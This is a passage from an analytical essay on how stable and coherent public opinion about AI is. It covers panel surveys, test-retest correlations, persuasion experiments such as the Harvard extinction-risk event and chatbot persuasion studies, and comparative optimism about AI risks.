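| Everyone | 160 of 400 fear it (40%) | 270 of 600 fear it (45%) |

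Among people who dislike AI, those who doubt its abilities are 25 points less likely to fear it than those who don't. Among people who like AI, the gap is 20 points. The bottom row combines the two groups and shows almost no gap, because people who dislike AI are more likely both to doubt its abilities and to fear it. A researcher therefore has to measure general dislike separately and compare people with the same level of dislike.

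Clearer Thinking's results allow only a weak test of whether people answer from a general feeling about AI. People who worried more about low-quality AI content also worried more about superintelligence, as we would expect if they were answering that way. The test is weak because someone can think that today's AI writes badly and still expect later systems to be dangerous.

The German survey comes closer, because people rated both how likely the developments were and how good or bad they would be. Expecting more of the developments to happen correlated with seeing more risk (0.21), but hardly at all with the good-or-bad rating (0.04), which can stand in for general feeling. The good-or-bad rating correlated with risk at −0.75. The standard formula for holding one answer constant then gives a correlation between expectation and risk of

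(0.21 + 0.04 × 0.75) / √[(1 − 0.04²)(1 − 0.75²)] ≈ 0.36.

Among people who felt equally positive about AI's effects, those who expected AI to do more also saw more risk. A general feeling about AI would not produce this result. The same calculation for the experts gives 0.37, so on this point the public's answers were as closely connected as the experts'. But the link is modest, and a habit of choosing high numbers could explain some of it. Expecting the 71 developments is also only a rough measure of believing that AI will be capable, because some, such as AI dividing society, don't require much ability.

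### Dates that should come in order

Logic alone can show whether some answers are consistent. AI can't exceed human abilities in general before it has matched them, so nobody should expect superintelligence earlier than human-level AI. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Americans' median estimates were two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence.

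The equal dates for human-level AI and superintelligence are consistent, since a human-level system might improve very quickly. The earlier date for AGI looks odder, because many researchers use that term for AI that matches humans at most tasks. But the Sentience Institute deliberately gave no definitions, so a respondent could reasonably have taken "general" to mean that one system can do many different things, which ChatGPT could already do in 2023.

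Medians can also hide contradictions. If three people expect human-level AI in 2, 5 and 9 years, and superintelligence in 9, 5 and 2 years respectively, both medians are five years. But the third person expects superintelligence seven years before human-level AI.

Experienced forecasters can also give dates in an odd order. The institute notes that in December 2023, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus implied that superintelligence would arrive four years before AGI. The site's questions defined the milestones in different ways, so an odd order may reflect the definitions more than the people answering.

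The 2023 dates are now old, and Pauketat's (2026) *2025 End of Year Summary* gives no new ones, though it reports that the institute ran another wave of AIMS with a supplement in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a more recent survey that asked experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public when they expected AGI and a period of rapid AI progress. Comparing each person's answers to those two questions would test consistency better than comparing medians.

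Another pair of answers from the 2023 supplement shows how little can be learned from totals. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to 105%, so at least 5% must have agreed with both. Those people could still be consistent if they expect humans to stay in control of AI and use it to build a catastrophic weapon. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% would have agreed with both. The overlap should be well below 27% if the public's views are coherent, but the totals are compatible with anything from 5% to 48%.

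### Experts who see a tool or an agent

The beliefs of the 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* were connected in more specific ways. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These beliefs support one another, since a system with such a drive would be harder to switch off.

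The experts' beliefs also matched what they wanted. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted AGI never to be built gave it an average of 1.8.

Answers differed more with specific knowledge here than they did with general knowledge in Clearer Thinking's survey. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts. Learning about the problem may have changed their minds, or experts who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it.

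The division between the two views may be less clear than it looks. Only about 10% of the invited experts took part, and the diagram of how the beliefs connect includes only the statements with the strongest correlations. About a tenth of the participants were AI safety researchers, who differed sharply from the rest on several statements. A small group with such different views can create correlations across the whole sample even if everyone else's beliefs are only loosely connected.

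## Whether the same people give the same answers later

A single survey, such as Clearer Thinking's, can't separate lasting views from noise. Neither can repeated polls that draw a fresh sample each time, because nobody answers twice. Measuring whether individuals' views are stable requires a panel study, which questions the same people more than once.

When someone in a panel gives different answers in two interviews, researchers can't tell whether she changed her mind or had the same mixed view all along, but with a third interview they often can.

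### Separating a changed mind from a noisy answer

In an invented panel of 1,000 people asked twice whether AI worries them, 700 have a fixed view and 300 flip a coin each time, as in Converse's simple model. About 150 of the coin flippers will give the same answer twice, so about 850 people (85%) repeat themselves, and the totals barely change.

In a second invented panel, everyone has a definite view and reports it perfectly, but each person has a 15% chance of switching sides between one interview and the next. After two interviews, this panel looks just like the first. The third interview separates them:

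| Share giving the same answer | Fixed views and coin flips | Real changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| First and second interviews | 85% | 85% |
| Second and third interviews | 85% | 85% |
| First and third interviews | 85% | 74.5% |

In the second panel, people's third answer matches their first if they switched neither time or both times, which has a probability of 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Agreement with the first answer therefore falls from 85% at the second interview to 74.5% at the third, because real changes accumulate. If the changes came from people answering at random, agreement would be the same at both interviews.

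People's answers presumably vary both because their positions change and because of noise. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to estimate the two together from three interviews. Like Achen's account, it treats each answer as a real position plus noise, but it lets the position change. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from real positions, and stability is the correlation between people's real positions at two times. The correlation between answers in consecutive interviews should then equal reliability times the stability over that interval, and the correlation between the first and third interviews should equal reliability times both stabilities. Multiplying the two consecutive correlations and dividing by the correlation between the first and third interviews cancels the stabilities and leaves the reliability.

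Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the correlations are 0.60 between the first and second interviews, 0.60 between the second and third, and 0.55 between the first and third. Then

reliability = 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.55 ≈ 0.65

stability from first to third = 0.55² / (0.60 × 0.60) ≈ 0.84.

About a third of the variation in answers on any one day is noise, and people's underlying positions moved only a little. With only two interviews, a researcher would have had a single correlation of 0.60, which rapid changes of mind could explain as well as noise could.

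The method assumes that the noise in one interview is unrelated to the noise in the next. If people remember their last answer and repeat it, this will usually raise the correlations between consecutive interviews most, and the formula will then overstate reliability and understate stability. The method also cannot show whether everyone's answers are somewhat noisy or a third of people are guessing.

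### Two panels on AI

Researchers at Tampere University surveyed 1,226 Finnish adults from an online panel in 2021. Of these, 828 answered again in 2022, 717 in 2023 and 653 (53%) in 2024 (Cvetkovic 2025, *Interactions With Smart Machines*). The questions covered 12 uses of AI, from medicine and traffic to dating services and political decision-making.

*A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) found that people who felt technology connected them with others viewed these uses of AI more favourably, and that a person's own attitudes tended to improve when this feeling grew. Random noise in a person's answers about AI wouldn't track changes in their feeling of connection, so some of the movement between years was systematic. But people may not have changed their minds about AI, since a good mood on the day could lift both sets of answers. These associations also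 don't show how closely a person's answers in 2024 matched their answers in 2021.

Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues (2023), in *Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, analysed answers from 827 people who rated the same 20 statements about AI in both 2021 and 2022. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average score went from 4.20 to 4.15 for the favourable statements and from 3.80 to 3.74 for the unfavourable ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

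Those are averages, but Bergdahl and colleagues also give a figure for how far scores varied within persons: 0.43 points for the favourable score and 0.50 for the unfavourable one. They don't print the correlation between the two years, but it can be estimated if these figures are the within-person standard deviations that their software normally produces. For the favourable score, which had a standard deviation of 1.15 across people,

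correlation ≈ 1 − 2 × (0.43 / 1.15)² ≈ 0.72.

The same calculation gives about 0.66 for the unfavourable score. So most people who liked AI more than others did in 2021 still did a year later, though scores often changed by half a point or more.

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, ran a panel with shorter gaps. It recruited Americans through the survey site Prolific and questioned them six times, at two-month intervals, between September 2024 and July 2025. The sample consisted mainly of AI users and did not represent the public. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) lists 1,007 people at the first interview and 514 at the last.

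One of the questions was whether AI seemed more like a tool or a social being. Luther and Sarigül predicted in *From Tools to Companions* that people would increasingly see AI as a social being, but they moved towards "tool". Their intention to use AI started high and also declined. These are group trends, so they don't show how many individuals changed their answers. The shift towards "tool" also conflicts with the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected from fresh samples up to August 2024, which increasingly described AI as human-like. Opinion may have turned after that, or choosing between "tool" and "social actor" may measure something different from completing a sentence about AI.

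Dropout makes even the group trends hard to interpret. The share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89%, and the number of non-users fell from about 241 to 55. Some non-users may have taken up AI, and others may have left the study. The last questionnaire, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave6*, also ended at once for anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it. Participants who had turned firmly against AI by then would be missing from the results, so the real fall in willingness to use AI may have been larger than the results show.

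The institute has put the anonymised answers online in its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, so anyone can now examine them person by person. Heise's method needs three interviews, and this dataset has six.

Larger panels have followed. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a US probability panel of 12,224 people in two waves over a year to find out which social groups were quickest to adopt language models. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,806 people in six European countries over three waves. People with lasting trust in political institutions, especially those of the European Union, were more favourable to AI. Some of the stability in people's views of AI may therefore come from a wider trust in institutions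 that they had before they thought about AI.

### Retests of attitude scales

Psychologists who design questionnaires do publish how closely the same people's scores correlate over time, because a scale that ranks people differently every month is of little use. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) tested a 12-statement scale called ATTARI-12 in *Attitudes Towards AI*. Half the statements favour AI and half oppose it, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't raise the score. Of 166 German students who completed the scale, 150 did so again about 31 days later, and their two scores correlated at 0.80.

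*Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* reports a test-retest reliability of 0.86 for a scale of attitudes to generative AI among 378 Chinese postgraduates. *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students* reports 0.96, but only 45 people took the retest, and they took it just two weeks later. That scale also measures knowledge and self-confidence as well as willingness to use AI.

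The table sets the retests with a known interval beside the estimates from Finland and the one correlation from Annenberg's surveys.

| Measure | People | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing AI readiness scale | 45 nursing students | 2 weeks | 0.96 |
| ATTARI-12 | 150 German students | About 1 month | 0.80 |
| Annenberg's question on AI's impact on the country | 1,241 US adults | About 4 months | 0.64 |
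| Finnish favourable score | 827 adults | 1 year | About 0.72 (estimated) |
| Finnish unfavourable score | 827 adults | 1 year | About 0.66 (estimated) |

All of these are far above the figure of about 0.3 that Converse found on a typical issue. Most of these comparisons are unfair to Converse's respondents, though, because he looked at single questions, and adding up 12 or 20 answers cancels much of the noise. Annenberg's figure is the fairest comparison because it also comes from one question, and it is still about twice as high as Converse's. The gap between interviews was much shorter than Converse's two years, but under his model the length of the gap makes no difference. This is fairly good evidence that most people have some lasting opinion of AI in general.

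It is much weaker evidence that they have lasting opinions on anything specific. A stable total can come from quite unstable answers. In the German retest, the statements hung together about as closely as they would if any two answers given on the same day correlated at 0.43. If each answer in the first month had correlated at only 0.38 with each answer in the second, including the answer to the same statement, the totals would still have correlated at

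12 × 0.38 / (1 + 11 × 0.43) ≈ 0.80.

A single statement could therefore have a correlation of about 0.4 even though the figure for the total score is high. Stein and colleagues also built the scale to measure one overall attitude and discarded statements that were too specific, so a lasting general feeling about AI is enough to keep a person's score steady.

### Researchers questioned three years apart

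Experts' forecasts offer a comparison, though the dates are now only of historical interest. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted 352 machine-learning researchers in 2019 who had answered a 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. In 2016, this group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2062. In 2019, the date was 2076.

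Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers in 2019. The new sample's combined forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for everyone in the 2016 survey, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But the new sample was asked about an easier milestone, machines that outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the similar dates could hide a shift towards later forecasts. The matched researchers' forecasts did move later.

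That 14-year shift was not statistically significant, and with 49 people it could easily be chance. It is also a change in the group's forecast, and individual forecasts may not have changed in the same way. Still, it is a reason not to expect the public to give the same date for superintelligence twice.

### Whether repeated questions create opinions

Being in a panel may change people's answers. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) describes the "cognitive stimulus hypothesis" that repeated interviews lead people to reflect on a subject and so affect their attitudes to it. The Tübingen participants had good reason to reflect, because the institute told them that the study was about how perceptions of AI evolve, and the last questionnaire alone took 25 to 35 minutes. Somebody who had never considered whether a chatbot is a tool or a social being could well have had an answer ready by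 the sixth time they were asked. In McGuire's experiment with syllogisms, which Converse described, a single earlier questionnaire made students' answers more consistent.

If interviews create opinions, answers should become more repeatable as a panel goes on. If 100 of the 300 coin flippers in the invented panel settle on whatever they said at the second interview, agreement between the first and second interviews is still 85%, but agreement between the second and third rises to 90%. Dropout can produce almost the same pattern. If those 100 people instead get bored and leave after the second interview, 800 of the remaining 900 repeat their answers at the third, which is 89%.

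Researchers could separate the two by asking a random half of a new panel about AI at the first interview and the other half about something else, then asking everyone about AI at the second. If the half asked about AI both times chose "don't know" less often at the second interview, and dropout was similar in both halves, the earlier questions would be the likely cause. No one has yet done this for AI, but the later waves of any panel probably make the public look more settled than it is.

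### Extinction and loss of control

Very little of the published panel evidence concerns extinction or loss of human control. The Finnish study asked about uses of AI, and the Tübingen results described above are about assistants such as ChatGPT and Alexa. *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* presents a short set of questions designed for large socio-economic panels, but they cover work, healthcare and education, so panels that adopt them will not add evidence on extinction or loss of control.

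Bergdahl and colleagues asked the same Finns twice, a year apart, to rate the statement "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people". It was one of the unfavourable statements in their scale, and the paper reports it only as part of the total. The estimated correlation of 0.66 is therefore almost no evidence of how stable the answers to that statement were.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the same 89 people's estimates of extinction risk before and after a single event at Harvard University, so it measures the event's effect on their views rather than whether those views last. The audience was also unusual. Their median estimate before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with the 11% that AI Impacts found among Americans online.

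General attitudes to AI may be more stable than answers about extinction, just as party loyalty was more stable than opinions on policy in Converse's work. But if people answer the extinction question from their overall feeling about AI, their answers could be nearly as stable as that feeling. To find out whether people hold a separate belief about extinction, researchers would need to compare people with the same overall attitude to AI and check whether those who gave extinction a higher probability in the first interview still did so in the next. If they did, their answers would reflect a lasting belief about extinction in particular.

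## Whether information and arguments change people's views

In a persuasion experiment, researchers give some people a reason to change their minds and compare them with people who did not get one. Views that shift with every message seem shallow, but people who never change their minds seem closed to evidence. People with a reasoned view should change it in response to relevant information, and should also change the beliefs that depend on that view.

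How far it should move depends on the message. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the message if the claim is true / chance of hearing it if the claim is false).

Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI will take most jobs by 2040 at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She reads a forecast that she thinks experts would be twice as likely to make if the claim were true as if it were false, so her odds should rise to 2 to 4, or 33%. She should stay at 20% if she thinks experts would be equally likely to make the forecast either way, or if she already took it into account last year. A respondent who doesn't change their estimate may therefore be stubborn, sceptical of the forecast or already informed.

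### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, and each saw a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group saw no date. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated and said how worried they were. They also rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

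People who read any of the forecasts were slightly more worried about job losses than those who read none. Forecasts with nearer dates did not generally worry people more than those with distant ones, and support for the policies did not change. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news item about the study, the forecasts also made little difference to when people expected job losses. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. People may have found it more credible, but with about 600 people in each group, all three forecasts could have had the same small effect and only one reached significance by chance.

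Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation risks are "stubborn", but later polls suggest that these beliefs can change. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 percentage points in the year to March 2026. Two years of news may change people's views even if a paragraph in a survey does not.

Disbelief is a simpler explanation. People who had just read that AI would take jobs in 2026 still gave much the same dates as everyone else, so they evidently hadn't accepted the forecast. Their doubt was reasonable in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. Some may instead have pushed an unwelcome thought aside, which would look the same in the results. Either way, the experiment can't show whether policy views depend on expected dates, because it hardly changed the dates people expected.

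Policy views may also depend little on when people expect job losses. Someone who thinks the government should retrain anyone who loses a job will think so whether the losses come in 2030 or 2060, and someone who opposes a basic income because of its cost has no reason to change their mind if the date changes.

Even people with well-connected beliefs might not have shown a visible change in policy views. Suppose the forecasts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry raised support for a policy by 0.3. Support should then rise by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. If the four groups were equal in size, 1,830 people read a forecast and 610 did not, so the typical difference due to chance alone would be

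√(1/1,830 + 1/610) ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

An effect of 0.03 would be too small to distinguish from noise. The 0.1 and 0.3 are invented, but any message that barely changes one belief is a weak test of whether other beliefs change with it.

Changing people's ideas about how AI affects work would be a better test than giving them a date. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) describes such an experiment, registered in June 2026 with a planned sample of 1,500. Some participants watch a video explaining how technology can replace workers, others watch one explaining how it can make workers more productive, and a control group learns about an unrelated economics topic. If people connect these beliefs to policy, the first two groups should come to differ in their policy views, as Magistro's Substituters and Complementers do. The researchers have not posted results.

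### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

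The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

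People did not judge AI's existential and immediate risks by one general feeling. A factor analysis placed the two kinds of risk on separate factors, and frightening headlines about extinction only somewhat increased fears of immediate harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, about half to two-thirds of the rise for existential risks, but only the first increase remained significant after correction. They had no reliable effect on how likely people thought immediate harms were.

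The University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, goes further and says that people clearly distinguish between abstract scenarios and tangible problems. Participants did rate existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, but the question covered only the next ten years, which favours harms that are already happening.

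Participants also rated how significant each outcome's impact would be if it occurred, and gave existential risks about the same ratings as immediate harms. If they clearly distinguished the two, they should have rated the impact of a catastrophe for humanity far higher than that of biased software. The German public similarly rated extinction no worse than automated hiring. People seem to distinguish these risks much more by likelihood than by severity.

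Some advocates have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern rises when messages focus on nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Menon and Zhang's results suggest a limit to this strategy, because their forecasts were about jobs and still didn't detectably change people's preferred policies.

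### Longer articles for and against AI

Longer messages can have larger effects. In May 2024, American researchers gave some people a mock news article of just over 400 words that described either how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education or its harms in those areas. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The analysis covered about 3,000 people, who answered on seven-point scales.

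| Question | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of AI on jobs, health care and other areas | 0.40 more positive | 0.80 more negative |
| Support for developing AI further | Up 0.24 | Down 0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant fall | Up 0.21 |
| Confidence that science solves problems | No significant change | Down 0.22 |

An earlier American experiment used a single sentence and a picture. Support for developing AI was 59% after a positive message, 55% after a negative one and 58% with neither, even though the negative message mentioned the end of humanity. A few alarming words evidently change people's views much less than a page of examples does.

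Part of the largest change may be people repeating what they had just read, since they were asked about AI's effect on education right after reading that AI would harm it. The result for regulation is more informative because it shows how much the articles also changed views on policy. The article on risks raised support for regulation by about a quarter as much as it lowered people's expectations of AI. The article on benefits did not significantly reduce support for regulation, which fits O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' finding that expecting benefits affects people's views on regulating AI much less than their views on using it.

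The drop in confidence in science was as large as the rise in support for regulation, but it looks less reasoned, because an article about AI's errors gives little reason to think worse of science as a whole. Some readers may have come to feel more negative about technology in general.

Bad news changed people's views about twice as much as good news did, the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce. The comparison is only fair if the two articles were equally convincing, which is hard to establish. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply that filter to the control group, so the groups may have differed slightly in attentiveness.

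### An evening at Harvard

At the Harvard University event in March 2026, people heard a much fuller case that AI could cause extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then spent about 50 minutes responding to a moderator's counterarguments and to the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was only one step on the scale, because people chose from seven ranges.

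Most people (61%) chose the same range again. Those who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Bayes' rule predicts this pattern if people were responding to the arguments, because an argument gives new information only to someone who hasn't heard it. A frightening atmosphere would presumably have affected everyone more equally.

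But people who had already heard the arguments started with estimates no higher than the newcomers'. If hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, theirs should have been higher. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people who read more about the subject also meet good rebuttals. The familiar group may also have been more sceptical before they heard the arguments. It isn't possible to tell from the survey which explanation is right, and the groups are small.

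The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same question twice in one evening, or from people feeling they were expected to give a higher number after such a talk. The paper treats people's increased confidence as evidence that they had really updated their beliefs, but a one-sided speech could also have made them more confident.

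The size of the change is not unusual. In ten earlier surveys of 50 people each, a single article or video about the danger raised the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 13.5% to 20.3%. The short written arguments in AI Impacts' largest round raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points.

### How far opinion moves on other issues

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide a comparison for judging whether views of AI are unusually easy to change. They studied views of universal basic income, a policy that Menon and Zhang also asked about. Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot the researchers had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view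 of a basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The single open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the quiet persuasion by 1 point.

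The experiments used different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale gives a rough comparison.

| Message | View measured | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines about existential risks (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause them | 6–7% |
| Mock article on AI's risks | AI's effects on daily life | 13% |
| The same article | Importance of regulation | About 4% |
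| Mock article on AI's benefits | AI's effects on daily life | 7% |
| Harvard event | Probability of catastrophe | 6% |
| Open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 12% |
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 1% |

The scales affect these numbers. When Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI's capability to cause existential risks on a ten-point scale, answers changed by only about 3% of the scale's length. Still, nothing in the table suggests that views of AI are much easier to change than views of a basic income. This is fairly weak evidence that views of AI are firm, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they expected few Americans to have firm opinions on it.

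The comparison also helps explain Menon and Zhang's result. Americans change their views of a basic income when a chatbot argues with them about it, so their views were probably not fixed, even though reading a forecast about AI did not change them. More likely, the forecast gave them no reason that they accepted or thought relevant. The two samples differ, though, and the chatbot could tailor its arguments to each person.

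The chatbot had little effect over eight weeks partly because it mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. Even among people whom its arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations. In experiments on AI, researchers make sure that everyone gets the message, usually with no reply from the other side. Outside the laboratory, people skip articles and hear competing arguments. This may explain why a few minutes of reading can change views of AI while Pew Research Center's measure of public concern stays almost flat for three years.

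### Whether the changes last

The experiments on AI described above measured people's views soon after the message but not weeks later. The closest evidence on whether such effects last comes from a side test by Velez and colleagues, who paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a positive view of it or weighed its advantages and disadvantages. The positive version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or 60%, remained three weeks later.

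Persuasion on political issues fades further with time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after British adults discussed politics with a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up after a median of ten months. By then, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

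Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the effect remained after ten months. If 60% had disappeared every month, only about one ten-thousandth would have remained (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001), so most of the change seems to disappear early while a small part stays. Zaller and Feldman's model would explain this if most of the considerations a message raises soon stop coming to mind, but people still recall a few of them months later. The lasting part is also evidence that people weren't only telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

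If opinions about AI fade at the same rate, the 12-point rise among newcomers at Harvard would shrink to about 2 points by the following January. That would help explain why people who already knew the arguments had not arrived with higher estimates. This is a guess, because nobody has followed up with that audience, and people who keep seeing the subject in the news might keep more of the change.

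### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll gives people more time to consider an issue than an ordinary poll does. Organisers recruit a cross-section of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. They answer the same questions before and after, ideally alongside a control group that does not deliberate. Deliberation can change opinions considerably on issues other than AI. Johnson's *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy?* describes 12-hour online deliberations on subjects such as climate change, after which participants had changed their views more than the control group and moved closer together across party lines.

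Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that applied the method to AI, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. The design could show whether information and discussion change views of AI regulation, but the law does not cover generative AI or the risk of extinction.

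In the lab's forum the following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. This does not show that they were persuaded, because an agent that needs approval is a different proposal from one that does not, and participants could have preferred the safer agent from the start.

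## Optimism about oneself compared with others

Someone can believe AI will put millions of people out of work and still expect to keep her own job. Comparative optimism is the tendency to rate one's own risk as lower than other people's. If it is common, people could sound alarmed when a pollster asks about AI's effects on society while feeling fairly safe themselves.

The psychologist Neil Weinstein made the idea well known with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students to estimate how much their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as lung cancer. Any one student might have been right, but students can't, on average, have better chances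 than their classmates.

Weinstein's students compared themselves with others directly. In the usual version of this method, people rate how likely an event is to happen to them, from −3 (much less likely than for the average person) to +3 (much more likely), and researchers treat an average below zero for a bad event as a sign of optimism. Researchers can instead ask people to rate their own risk and the average person's risk separately, then subtract one rating from the other. In *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report some evidence that direct comparisons make people appear more biased than separate ratings do.

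Some researchers prefer to have people rate their own risk and other people's risk separately, because a single comparison can't show whether people underrate their own risk or overrate everyone else's. The few studies that checked estimates against actual risks suggest that overrating other people's risk is the bigger mistake. If the same is true of AI, people's lower estimates of the risk to themselves may be more accurate than their higher estimates of the risk to everyone else.

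### When most people really are safer than average

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique that borrows Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias at all can produce results like his. Suppose that AI threatens the jobs of 100 people unequally. Ten of them face a 55% risk of losing their jobs and the other 90 face a 5% risk. The average risk is

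(10 × 55% + 90 × 5%) / 100 = 10%,

so 90 people out of 100 are right to say that their risk is below average. If those 90 choose −1 on the scale and the other ten choose +3, the average answer is −0.6, which looks like optimism. To bring it to zero, the ten would have to choose +9, but the scale stops at +3. With separate ratings in percent, the problem disappears, because people's estimates of their own risk would average 10%, the same as the average person's risk.

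Separate ratings can still mislead, for a reason that Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain. People tend to overestimate rare risks, because an error has more room to go up than down. Suppose AI will actually harm 10 people in 100, but everyone believes the figure is 20. Each person also has a clue about their own exposure, such as the kind of work they do. The clue points to danger for 80% of the people AI will harm and for 20% of the rest. Anyone who correctly combines the clue with the mistaken figure will put their own risk at 50% if the clue points to danger, and at about 6% if it doesn't. The clue points to danger for 26% of people, so the average estimate of one's own risk is

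0.26 × 50% + 0.74 × 6% ≈ 17%,

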